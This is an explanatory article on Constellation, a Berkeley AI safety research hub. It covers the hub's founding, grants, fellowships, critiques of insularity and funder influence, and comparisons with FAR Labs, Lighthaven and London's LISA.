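# Constellation and the case for putting AI safety researchers in one shared space

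## What Constellation is and why it thinks proximity matters

Constellation is a research center in Berkeley, California, where people from many organizations work side by side on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It occupies five floors of a downtown office building, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*. Most of the people there work for outside research groups, AI companies, universities, government bodies and grantmakers. Constellation gives them desks, daily meals, seminars and a shared channel on the chat service Slack.

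The nonprofit Constellation Institute runs the center as field-building, meaning work that increases the number, skill or cooperation of people in a field, rather than the research itself. The founding idea is that people who share a site week after week will do better research, find jobs and recruits sooner, and know more about each other's plans than if they met at conferences and wrote to each other in between. Berkeley and London have other hubs (sites that regularly host AI safety people from more than one organization) based on versions of the same idea.

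### From Redwood project to institute

Constellation grew out of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gave $3 million for the office. The grant record, *Constellation — Coworking Space*, calls Constellation "a project of Redwood Research". It describes a space for professionals from roughly 20 organizations, including some Open Philanthropy staff, whose projects aimed to improve humanity's long-run future, a somewhat wider remit than AI.

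Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood Research, led it for two years and then became chief executive of Constellation, according to Redwood's *Nate Thomas*, a short biography. Constellation's *Director of Business Operations*, a recruitment brief, lists Thomas and James Bregan as the organization's co-founders, Meghna Mann as its president and about 30 employees. The leadership has since changed. The Org's *Nate Thomas*, a directory entry, lists Thomas as a founder and adviser, and as of autumn 2026 Constellation names Nicole Ross as interim chief executive. Ross previously ran Constellation's convening team and, before that, worked at Coefficient Giving.

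After the first grant, Constellation received two more in June 2024, totaling $16.75 million, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. They were for research, alignment workshops, residencies, fellowships and the costs of running them. Open Philanthropy also gave $3.2 million in general support sometime after June 2023. The four grants add up to almost $23 million.

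The number of people on site has grown quickly, though Constellation has counted them in several ways. In May 2025, Constellation (2025) reported over 100 people a week in an invitation to apply for a fellowship. An undated employer profile from Constellation, evidently later, raises the figure to over 200 a week. By April 2026, Constellation's *Director of Business Operations* (2026) reported 250 people working there each day and a wider network of 600. That same spring, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, a call for applicants, promised "300+ weekly visits from experts", though one person who comes in every weekday makes five visits. Since 250 people a day means at least 250 a week, weekly use seems to have more than doubled within a year, unless "over 100" was a large understatement in 2025.

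The number of organizations has changed much less. A physicist who spent two weeks there in late 2025 heard on the introductory tour that fifteen to twenty safety organizations worked in the building, many of them small teams working on one specific problem (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025). Constellation itself says "dozens", most likely because it counts the employers of individual members and visitors as well as the teams with offices. Either way, more people working on related problems now share one site and can meet without arranging to.

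Constellation chooses who gets in, a practice that goes by the name of curation. Established teams and individuals can have ongoing access if their work fits the mission and, as Constellation's *Programs* has it, "benefits from proximity to our network". Everyone else comes on a short visit or through a program:

- The Astra Fellowship pairs people who want to enter the field with senior mentors for about five months. Under the terms in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those who run experiments on AI models get about $15,000 a month more for computing.
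- The Visiting Fellowship is for researchers who already have a project and, ideally, their own funding. They come for three to six months, and Constellation covers travel, housing, meals and office space. More than 100 researchers came this way in 2024.
- The Incubator gives founders of new organizations four months of funding, operational support and access to the network.
- The Generator Residency, new in summer 2026, is a three-month program for generalists, the people who run projects and organizations. By November 2026 it had produced two further programs, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an intensive for technical people moving into policy.
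- Constellation also hosts or supports fellowships that belong to others, among them the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Fellowship and MATS, a training program for new safety researchers.

### Capacity, capability, cooperation

An organization's theory of change is its account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Lead*, another job advertisement, gives the organization's most compact version. It says the AI safety field "lacks the capacity, capability, and cooperation" needed to get the world safely through transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. To increase capacity, Constellation works on mobilization: finding talented people, advising them through career changes and introducing them to employers. To improve capability, it incubates new organizations and helps existing ones grow. To promote cooperation, it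 works on convening, which covers the shared workspace and events. In 2025 Constellation's *Head of Communications*, also an advertisement, called convening the "core activity".

Of these activities, only convening obviously needs a building. A recruiter can place people by phone, and an incubator can send money and legal help anywhere. So the case for a large shared site depends on the belief that the other activities go better among people who already see each other every day.

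Constellation's *Research Program Manager*, a job posting from summer 2025, suggests why it believes this. The organization describes an "overhang" of good project ideas, talented people who want to work on them, and experts who would happily give feedback, with too little infrastructure to bring them together. This is slightly at odds with the claim that the field lacks capacity, because if able people are waiting for work, the shortage is of ways to use them. But it does help explain the building, since putting many people in one place is one way to match them with projects and advisers. Another is to pay a manager to do much of the matching by hand. The posting advertised that job, and Constellation was willing to let an exceptional candidate do it remotely.

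The other part of the argument concerns time. In *Program Manager, Community*, Constellation contrasts itself with conferences and summits. It argues that because its site operates continuously, relationships and conversations can develop, leading to trust, collaboration and shared insight. The likely reasoning is that strangers at a conference get perhaps half an hour together, and both have reason to present finished work. If they instead eat lunch in the same room for four months, they can see whose predictions hold up and who keeps a confidence, and they can return to a disagreement after thinking about it. They also expect to meet again, which gives them more reason to be careful with other people's secrets.

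If that is how the trust arises, it depends on the length of the stay at least as much as on the building. Constellation also receives hundreds of people each year for shorter visits, which are probably closer to a long conference. Trust of this sort also has to be maintained. The same advertisement was for someone to shape how people at the site interact, through the layout of the space, the meals, the Slack and the general culture. In it, Constellation admitted that this work had received little attention for a year or more and had never had a dedicated owner.

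The argument is that proximity helps AI safety through research, hiring and coordination. Each depends on conditions that could easily fail, and only part of each requires people to be physically present.

### Better research through chance meetings

Constellation tells prospective visiting fellows that collaborations start at lunch, when one person describes their work, another offers an idea or some help, and the two are soon working together. Smaller exchanges happen more often, as when a researcher stops by a colleague's office and gets an opinion on the spot. Hearing an objection before running an experiment is much more useful than hearing the same objection from a reviewer six months later.

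Conversation can also change which projects people choose. In a testimonial that Constellation publishes, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says talks there played an essential part in forming his views on how AI might cause harm and which research to prioritize. Constellation also says that some papers exist only because their authors met there.

For this to work, people's problems have to be close enough that a neighbor's comment is useful, but different enough that the neighbor knows something new. They have to be willing to talk about unfinished work, which is harder for staff of competing AI companies. The comment has to come while the project can still change. And the shared space only makes a difference if the two people wouldn't soon have found each other anyway. That last condition is hard to meet in a field this small, since researchers on related problems tend to read each other's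 papers and have friends in common.

Sharing a building doesn't guarantee that people will meet. The physicist in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* reports making "a concerted effort to sit at different tables", and so met people who worked well outside the host organization's subject, including staff of Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI models. A visitor who ate with the same colleagues every day would presumably have met far fewer. Some collaborations there also began through a program rather than by chance. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean say in a testimonial published by Constellation that they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through the Astra Fellowship, and that the scenario they began to develop during the program became *AI 2027*. Such a program selects fellows and gives them mentors, which it could do without a shared workspace.

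Only a fairly narrow part of collaboration requires sharing a space. Researchers need to be in the same place to hear about projects they had no reason to ask about, from people they had no reason to email, and to interrupt each other easily. Once two researchers know they should talk, they can do most of the rest over a call and in a shared document.

### Hiring people whose work the employer has seen

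Research ability is hard to judge from a CV, and a bad hire does serious harm to a small organization. A hub lets organizations observe candidates at length before hiring them. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group with its headquarters inside Constellation, typically has candidates spend ten weeks as visiting researchers and makes a full-time offer if both sides are happy. The Astra fellowship can work the same way. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team there.

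Alex Mallen, who came to Redwood through the Visiting Fellowship, is more careful than most testimonials about what the program changed. Mallen says that without the fellowship, the move to Berkeley and the Redwood job probably wouldn't have happened, "at least not within the year" that followed. This claim is about the hub's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and it is partly about speed. Giving a good researcher a year's head start is useful, but less useful than starting a career that would otherwise never have begun.

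The channel works only if employers on site have vacancies and money, and if what they see over a few months predicts how someone will do in the job. It also requires that they wouldn't have hired the same people regardless. Constellation reports that most of Astra's first cohort now work in the field, but selection effects alone could produce that figure if careful admissions picked people who would have done well anyway. Applicants to the 2026 strategy and governance stream had to supply at least two references, and Constellation encouraged them to include one from its own network, so some of the vouching takes place before anyone arrives.

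Hiring seems to depend less on the building than research does. A mentor can judge a fellow's work from code, drafts and weekly calls. Constellation's mobilization staff can make introductions by email, and Astra lets UK fellows work from the London Initiative for Safe AI and considers remote applicants in rare cases. But sharing a site also lets people other than the mentor get to know a fellow. A team two floors up, with no formal link to the fellow, may see how that person argues at a seminar or takes criticism at dinner, and remember it when a job opens. Candidates can judge employers in the same way, which matters for people about to move across the world.

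### Learning each other's plans

AI companies, outside evaluators, governments and funders all make plans that depend on what the others will do. An evaluator wants to know which tests a company would act on. A funder wants to avoid paying for a project that a company's own safety team has half finished. Most of this information is published late or never. If the people making these plans eat in the same room, they can correct each other's guesses early, and someone may drop a redundant project or notice work that no one is doing.

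Constellation's convening staff organize retreats and workshops, and its Senior Briefings Program arranges visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about risks from AI. The Astra mentors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood, the think tank RAND and several policy groups. Coefficient Giving, the field's main grantmaker, employs 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists. A researcher at the site can therefore find out what the grantmaker considers promising well before writing an application. This closeness also contributes to the criticism that Constellation is insular.

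Coordination probably requires the most from the people involved. They have to know their organization's real plans, be free to discuss them, and have enough standing to change something. A junior employee with a confidentiality agreement meets none of these conditions, and regular lunches with people from other organizations don't change that. The relevant organizations also have to be there. Much of government work on AI happens in Washington and London, and an official who visits for a few days has little time to build the kind of trust that Constellation describes as growing slowly.

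Physical presence looks hardest to replace for candid conversation. People will say things in person that they won't put in an email someone could forward, especially about their employer's doubts or failures. Researchers can read published plans anywhere, but they probably need a shared space to speak candidly about unpublished ones, at least until they know each other well enough to trust a message.

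### Osmosis and the Slack channel

*How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (tlevin, 2024) describes a rough test of the value of being there in person. A policy researcher who lived in Washington, and had last spent substantial time in the Bay Area in September 2023, came to Constellation for a few weeks partly to absorb "through osmosis" how technical safety work had changed. It then seemed more productive to ask on the Constellation Slack first and have conversations after reading the answers.

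The answers were good. One respondent wrote that AI control was on the rise. Another pointed to better "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that many top teams had turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable parts, and that they had yet to beat simpler methods in a fair comparison on a real task. Others described company efforts to plan safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and growing interest in securing models against theft.

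Taken at face value, this is evidence against the need to share a space. A typed question got a newcomer up to date faster than sitting among experts was expected to, and nobody had to be in Berkeley to answer it. The respondents then agreed to publication, so anyone online could read the same briefing for free. When someone already knows what to ask, a chat channel with the right people in it seems to be enough.

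But the channel was full of the right people because Constellation had gathered them, and the researcher asked there during a stay at the site. Some replies also contained information that isn't in papers, such as a mention of unpublished work at Redwood and rumors of failed experiments in scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work humans cannot easily check. People share that sort of thing more readily with a group they know, and several agreed to be quoted in the post only anonymously. Constellation treats the Slack as part of what it builds, alongside the meals and the rooms. The episode doesn't show whether a members' Slack would stay so frank if its members had never shared a building. A stay of a few weeks is also a weak test of osmosis, since the argument for continuous operation is about relationships that take months to develop.

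None of the replies mentioned governments' sudden concern about AI risk, which a commenter on *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* considered one of the biggest changes of the year. The commenter wondered whether this was partly because Constellation is geographically and culturally part of the Bay Area. tlevin agreed that people there might systematically neglect policy, but attributed the omission mostly to the question, which had asked for technical news. The people answering also generally knew that the person asking worked on policy in Washington.

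## Objections to concentrating the field in one place

Better research, faster hiring and closer coordination are good only if the people who get them are making the world safer. The founders of an earlier Berkeley office similar to Constellation closed it after they came to doubt that the people they hosted were doing so.

### An office its founders regretted

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. The offices were for people working on threats to human survival and on other projects from two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who are interested in reasoning well. The offices closed on March 24, 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran them, had explained why in messages to users, which they then published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone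 Offices* (2023).

Habryka had valued the offices on the assumption that the community around them was "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". An office helps a community grow and move faster even if it is going the wrong way, and by early 2023 Habryka thought there was a serious chance that this one was. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, had just collapsed in a fraud, and Habryka didn't consider its dishonesty much of an outlier. Habryka also thought that people from the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and guessed that safety researchers' work on training models from human ratings had made AI easier to sell and so attracted a great deal of investment.

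A hub could do harm by working as intended, because helping safety researchers find each other presumably also helps some of them find jobs at AI companies, where they may speed up the technology they are worried about.

Some commenters disputed the premise. One had come to think an AI catastrophe much less likely than before, and therefore concluded that Lightcone's influence had been large and positive. Another asked what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023. A better reply is that Habryka's doubts are about the community, and would count equally against a good forum or conference. Lightcone seems to agree. In a later comment under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the team said it had not concluded that physical spaces were unimportant, and by then it was running Lighthaven, a campus with a different design.

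A hub can also choose whose influence it amplifies. When a commenter pointed this out, Lightcone replied that the offices existed to support effective altruism as a whole, so the staff couldn't decide alone who belonged. They had let in people they didn't much respect because those people were in good standing. Constellation has a narrower remit and can be more selective, but more then depends on whether it chooses well.

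Pace's complaints were more practical and more relevant to Constellation. Pace argued that an office leaves little room for experiments in improving a culture, because the host has mostly promised to supply a basic resource and "then to get out of people's way". Pace would have preferred something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, with a small office attached. Participants in SERI MATS (now MATS) came for two and a half months, but Pace thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to pick out the few who merited further investment.

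Pace also saw few new projects come out of collaboration in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. This counts against Constellation's claim to prospective fellows that collaborations start at lunch. It also fits poorly with Habryka's worry, since offices that produced so few new projects can't have accelerated very much. Pace and Habryka could both be right if the offices mainly helped existing teams continue their work and attracted more people to join them.

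The users were more favorable. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations based there and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of benefits that the managers hadn't known about. One user later wrote that having so many alignment researchers to talk to had made them learn more than three times as fast. That is one person's guess, and it compares the office with a place where nobody else worked on alignment. It doesn't contradict Pace on new projects, because it is about learning, but it suggests that new projects were the wrong thing to count, or at least not the only thing. Another commenter understood that the resident organizations had raised money for a replacement office within weeks, from the same pool of funders. If so, the organizations thought a shared office was worth keeping, and the closure did little to slow the community that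 Lightcone had come to distrust.

### Inner circles, and funders at the next table

When organizers choose who may use a space, everyone else also learns where they stand. Habryka wrote in October 2022 that "inner circle dynamics" had become a lot worse as Lightcone and Constellation came into existence and more money and status arrived. Habryka had founded one of the two offices and was usually well informed, yet still worried about being left out of something important. Habryka also gave in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and came to see this as probably "a terrible mistake".

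Besides hurting feelings, this can make newcomers harder to judge. If access leads to jobs and grants, newcomers have a reason to perform for the people who can provide them, and employers learn less from months of casual contact. One person Pace interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer cared about some research or was working out how the rewards worked, because both kinds of newcomer asked such similar questions.

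On the other hand, a field this small would have an inner circle even without shared offices, and a circle based on friendships and shared houses may be harder to join than an office that takes applications. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, an AI publication that is itself mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, the independent researcher Alex Altair describes having to vet strangers who apply to join a team, whereas with someone familiar "it's just so much easier". A fellowship gives strangers a way to become known. Habryka's observation is also not enough to separate the effect of the offices from that of the money, which arrived at the same time.

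Rank matters more when some of the senior people work for a funder, and Constellation has many mentors from one, Coefficient Giving. When Redwood still ran the office, one of the funder's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Transformer warns that when funders and researchers share a few buildings, people may mistake groupthink for truth.

The more specific worries are inferred from who shares the office, not from findings about particular grants. Researchers who eat with a grantmaker's staff may hesitate to criticize its priorities and may adopt them more readily. The staff will know more about projects in the building than about equally good ones in Toronto, and may be more likely to fund the projects they know. When Constellation applies for its next grant, the people assessing the application may work there themselves.

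The Lightcone Offices come closer to direct evidence. Pace wrote that invitations in the final year had depended mostly on good standing in the community, and gave major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX as one sign of it. Those two funders and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supplied most of Lightcone's own money, according to Lightcone's reply in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* So a grant helped people get into an office that the same grantmakers were paying for. Being there then plausibly helped them get the next grant, but Pace doesn't say so.

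Supporters of having funders on site argue that they make better grants when they can see the work. Written applications favor people who write them well, while a funder down the hall also hears about failed experiments and sees how researchers respond to them. Defenders of the funder's seat on Redwood's board made a related point, that funders commonly take such seats and that FTX's investors drew criticism for not having one. But a board seat is public and comes with formal duties, unlike influence over lunch. Having people who don't work at Constellation assess Constellation's own grants would remove some of the risk.

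### Shared assumptions

Habryka reported that a lot of people in AI alignment found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley, and that many said they thought better after getting away, though Habryka didn't know whether their work showed this. A commenter on the post blamed a powerful but vague status hierarchy, which made people feel they had to hold certain views to seem sensible.

A 2024 exchange raised this kind of worry about Constellation. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had just closed after the university stopped it from hiring and raising money. In *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, Habryka (2024) proposed a successor, and a commenter who had spent time at FHI compared FHI with Constellation.

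The commenter thought Constellation's focus led to fewer very novel ideas. In the commenter's deliberately exaggerated example, someone turns up with a model of how aliens might build AGI (AI about as generally capable as a person). People at Constellation would discuss it for fifteen minutes at lunch, ask how it helps, and go back to work. At FHI, four people would spend three hours on it at a whiteboard, and one would offer to draft a paper. The commenter also thought it would be more acceptable at FHI to question whether AI risk was real. But the commenter hadn't been to Constellation for a while, saw a lot of good in its focus, and wasn't sure that it should change anything.

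Someone who works at Constellation replied that jobs explain most of the difference. FHI paid people to research whatever they liked, while most people at Constellation have employers who expect specific work. They thought Constellation might now be the best place to get good answers about the aliens. The first commenter agreed that jobs matter, but argued that they do so mainly by shaping the culture. At FHI, even people with other duties had often joined in on the big questions, and visitors to Constellation felt less drawn to do so.

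What a hub should do depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is people's jobs, livelier lunch conversation won't help much, and the remedy is to pay some people to do open-ended research. (Constellation was advertising salaried research positions at the time.) If the cause is culture, those researchers would probably drift toward their neighbors' priorities anyway. The jobs explanation seems right for the aliens, since an evaluator with a deadline has good reason to go back to work. It is less convincing as an explanation of why people would hesitate to question AI risk, since that takes no longer than any other lunch conversation.

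Selectivity alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because FHI was selective too. Anders Sandberg, whose history of the institute Habryka quotes, recalls that it extended perhaps 30% of its initial short contracts. But Sandberg also lists tolerance for eccentrics among the reasons for its success, so FHI may well have welcomed the sort of people Habryka regretted keeping out.

Transformer cites the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, as an example of a few ideas coming to dominate the wider field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called it "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This is weak evidence against hubs, because money and Anthropic's prestige could have produced the same rush among people who never shared an office.

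Closeness may also help unusual ideas survive. On this view, new ways of thinking tend to come from a scene, meaning a few people whose ideas support each other, a larger group who develop those ideas, and often a place to meet. Members can work out what follows from their premises without defending them to every newcomer, and they feel less pressure to defer to outsiders. AI safety needed some of that protection, since until recently most academics considered it a fringe concern. Another example is Epoch, an AI research group whose members became known for expecting slower progress than much of the safety field and for worrying less about alignment.

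The same protection covers mistakes. One commenter who had mentioned a short forecast at Epoch felt that the response was closer to disgust than to curiosity. The argument supports having several scenes with different premises, so it supports Constellation as one of them but gets weaker as Constellation draws in more of the field.

### The distance from courts and legislatures

Constellation will still be in Berkeley whatever it does about its culture. Critics of the wider community's attachment to the city argue that binding limits on AI will need support from judges, regulators, legislators and conservatives, and that AI safety people there seldom meet any of them. Classical liberals and rule-of-law conservatives ought to be natural allies, because they have long opposed unaccountable central planners, and an AI system with more power than voters, courts and markets would be one. But the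 critics say that in parts of Berkeley, a person can lose friends for treating such a conservative as an equal. One critic went through an online discussion of some 160 comments about where to put a headquarters, and found that the participants had paid far more attention to Lyme disease than to which kinds of people they would never meet there.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, extends the complaint to cover the general public. It cites a two-year-old survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's mistakes, mainly overly theoretical argument and insularity. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that show up will shape the result.

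The commentator Anton Leicht rejects a popular movement. Leicht expects it to end up campaigning for things like data center moratoriums and to drop the issue of extinction risk, which should be its main concern. In Leicht's view, the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. If that is right, a close community of experts is closer to what the field needs, although it could just as well be in Washington.

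Nearly all of this criticism is of the Bay Area community, and neither Transformer article mentions Constellation. A research center needs staff from AI companies to come in regularly, and San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, is 13 miles from Constellation. The center doesn't have to be a political coalition as well. Other organizations can do the political work in Washington, and Constellation also hosts some people from government.

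Even so, part of the criticism applies to Constellation. The more useful the site becomes, the more reason people have to move to Berkeley rather than Boston or Washington. And if people there change each other's plans over lunch, as the argument for coordination holds, anyone who is never at lunch doesn't have that influence. A skeptical judge or a Republican legislative aide, for example, probably first hears about a plan when it is too late to change it much.

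## How other hubs are designed

FAR Labs and Lighthaven are in Berkeley, like Constellation, but they are designed differently. FAR Labs is a small office belonging to a research group, and Lighthaven is a former hotel that earns most of its income from conferences and residential programs. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is more like Constellation in design, but it is near a different government and pool of researchers.

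| | Constellation | FAR Labs | Lighthaven | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets in** | Teams and individuals whose work fits the mission; program fellows | Mainly organizations, plus some individuals, by application | Paying clients and their guests; a few chosen residents | Small organizations, individuals and training programs, by application |
| **Length of stay** | Ongoing, or three to six months for most fellows | Up to four weeks for visitors; longer for members | A weekend to a few months; longer for residents | Short visits, program terms or long-term residence |
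| **Who pays** | Mostly grantmakers | Members, with grants for programs and visitors | Clients, with donors covering the gap | Grantmakers and long-term residents |
| **Operator's other work** | Fellowships, incubator, events | Research, workshops, grants | LessWrong, websites, a few events of its own | Mostly support for other people's programs |
| **Location** | Berkeley | Berkeley | Berkeley | London |

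### A small office run by a research group

FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. Its operator, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, had been a tenant of the Lightcone Offices. By December, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the new office also housed MATS, which had run a cohort at the Lightcone Offices, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. Part of the Lightcone community therefore continued nearby, but with a narrower membership rule that requires members to work on AI safety or something close to it, such as advocacy or fundraising for the field.

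The office had about 30 members in its first months and about 40 by the end of 2023, most of them from four organizations. FAR.AI was aiming for 40 to 50, so the small size was at least partly a choice. A newcomer to an office this small can meet nearly everyone within a couple of weeks without an organizer's help, but few of the members are likely to work on the same problem. A team that is hiring will also see fewer candidates than it would at Constellation.

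Members' dues are meant to cover the office's ordinary running costs, and in its first year it ran at cost or a slight loss. Grants pay for programs, workshops and outside visitors. Under the current terms, FAR.AI hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover costs. Dues give each organization a regular reason to consider whether the office is worth the money. But nonprofit tenants probably pay their dues out of grants, so that money still comes partly from philanthropy.

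Unlike a pure landlord, a research group that runs an office employs researchers, so it knows what they need, and it would have to rent space for its own staff anyway. But it may eventually want the desks for itself. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually. If most of them work in Berkeley, and the office is still about the size it was in 2023, FAR.AI could fill much of it.

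FAR.AI also gives grants, using $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and for now considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts. This could raise the same worry as Coefficient Giving's presence at Constellation, but the current grants FAR.AI lists go to academics at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich, so it doesn't seem to be mainly funding its own tenants.

### Paying guests and a few residents

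Lightcone was looking for a permanent campus well before it gave up its offices. In interviews, LessWrong's main contributors had said that difficulty finding collaborators and getting good feedback held them back more than anything a better website could fix. Lightcone rented the offices on three-month leases, partly to test ways of addressing this, as Habryka explains in The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast interview *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*.

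The campus was originally the Rose Garden Inn, a badly neglected hotel. Lightcone rented the whole hotel for two months, held events there and began repairing the worst rooms before committing to buy. Habryka recalls signing the final agreement two days after FTX collapsed. Lightcone borrowed the $16.5 million purchase price from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. It put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million.

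Lighthaven has seven buildings, with beds for 80 people and room for conferences of up to 600, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Its designers thought carefully about how people start conversations. At an ordinary conference, people talk standing up in hallways, and groups can grow to 20 or more, with most people just listening. Lighthaven has dozens of small seating areas, indoors and out, that become uncomfortable with more than about eight people. Habryka's principle is "privacy with mutual visibility". Two people can talk without being overheard, but a third can see them from across the garden and judge from their posture whether to join them. Lighthaven tries to produce many chance meetings in a weekend, whereas Constellation relies on months of shared lunches.

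Lightcone's long-run plan is for people to stay for different lengths of time. Some come for a weekend event, some for a program of several weeks, some as visiting fellows for months, and a few for years. Each group is supposed to supply people for the next. Lightcone compares the short-term guests to a river and the people who remain to the sediment that forms its shore. The permanent group was still small in November 2024, when Lightcone named six people it supported on campus permanently, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

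Payment is the other main change from the old offices. Lightcone had spent weeks furnishing a second floor there for a MATS cohort without charging for the work. When MATS came to the new campus in 2023, it paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings for two months. Lightcone's staff had come to think they could learn how much people valued the space better by charging for it than by giving it away. For groups it knew well, Lightcone asked the most they would pay, estimated its own extra cost, and charged the midpoint.

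This deals with several faults Lightcone had seen in its offices. Clients who book a weekend have to decide whether the place is worth the price, and they leave when it ends, so the host doesn't have to evict anyone who turns out to be a poor fit. Renting rooms to a group also doesn't imply that Lightcone endorses its members. One employee wrote that they were mostly happy to trade with anyone, whatever their worldview. And the staff can choose the few people they invite to stay from those they have already seen at work, rather than by reputation or grant size.

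Habryka told The Bayesian Conspiracy that Lighthaven is one of Lightcone's "lowest trust" projects. LessWrong needs donors who believe in its mission, whereas a venue can support itself if clients like the rooms. That was one reason to go ahead with buying Lighthaven when the field had just lost its second-largest source of money.

The price is a less independent test than it looks, though, because many clients are nonprofits spending grants, so what they can pay depends partly on the same few funders. Lightcone also gives large discounts, sometimes charging nothing, to groups it thinks are making the world better, so its staff still have to judge whose work deserves help. Turnover is another drawback if Constellation is right that trust takes months to grow, since a weekend conference is too short for that, though a two-month program may be long enough.

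Lighthaven comes close to covering its costs. In 2024 it took in about $1.8 million and spent $2.6 million, including $1 million in interest, and Lightcone Infrastructure predicted Lighthaven would break even in 2025. Revenue in 2025 reached about $3.2 million, well above the forecast, but costs rose to $3.6 million, and donors covered the remaining $400,000. About $300,000 of the costs was property tax, which Lightcone will get back if it wins an exemption. For 2026 Lightcone expected revenue to grow by $100,000 to $200,000, which would still leave a small gap if costs stayed level.

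The Lighthaven campus nearly pays for itself, and the greater danger to it comes from the cost of Lightcone's other work. In late 2025 Lightcone said it needed about $2 million in donations to carry on as before in 2026, mostly for LessWrong and other projects that earn little. With less than $1.4 million, it expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven.

Lightcone depends on individual donors partly because it lost its largest institutional donor. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone says the foundation did this to protect its own reputation, and that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought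 LessWrong was well worth funding.

### The case for London

LISA opened in September 2023 to house small organizations, independent researchers and training programs. Its founders (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues) argue that London has many capable researchers and engineers who want to work on AI safety but can't or won't move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. This is probably their best argument, because Constellation's advantages are irrelevant to someone who is staying in London anyway and would otherwise work at home or in an ordinary office.

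They also point out that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that researchers and policymakers there are within half an hour of one another. The British government had just held the first AI safety summit and set up an institute to test advanced models. A London hub partly addresses the complaint that Berkeley is too far from government, but it doesn't bring researchers closer to Congress.

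Britain's immigration rules are easier on visiting researchers than America's, which also makes London a practical place for training programs to run international cohorts. Fox and colleagues say that when a cohort ends, many strong graduates can't find a safety job because there are so few, and that researchers who work alone get less done. LISA offers people at this stage a desk, colleagues who will criticize an idea at short notice, and help with visas and accommodation. It also planned to take on legal and financial administration for new groups so that founders could get on with their research.

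Some people asked whether the government's institute made LISA redundant. Fox and colleagues reply that the institute focuses on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA has room for more basic research. They add that Apollo Research, a LISA tenant, partners with the institute. Their reply seems right, and a government body was unlikely to give desks to independent researchers with unproven ideas.

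LISA hosts some short-term visitors free and charges long-term residents rates that depend on their circumstances. It promises that cost will not keep out anyone doing leading research. Grants make up the difference. Open Philanthropy gave £640,000 over two years for the coworking space, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a further £563,600 in general support from July 2024 and £1,268,000 from March 2025. These grants total about $3.2 million, roughly a seventh of what Open Philanthropy has given Constellation.

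LISA lists three resident organizations: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior; Leap Labs; and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It also lists five training programs (LASR, MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal) and many individual researchers. All of the named organizations and programs except Pivotal appear in the founders' original account, so either unusually few tenants have left or the list is out of date. LISA also draws people who don't work there to events, including hackathons run with BlueDot and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill that more than 120 people signed up for.

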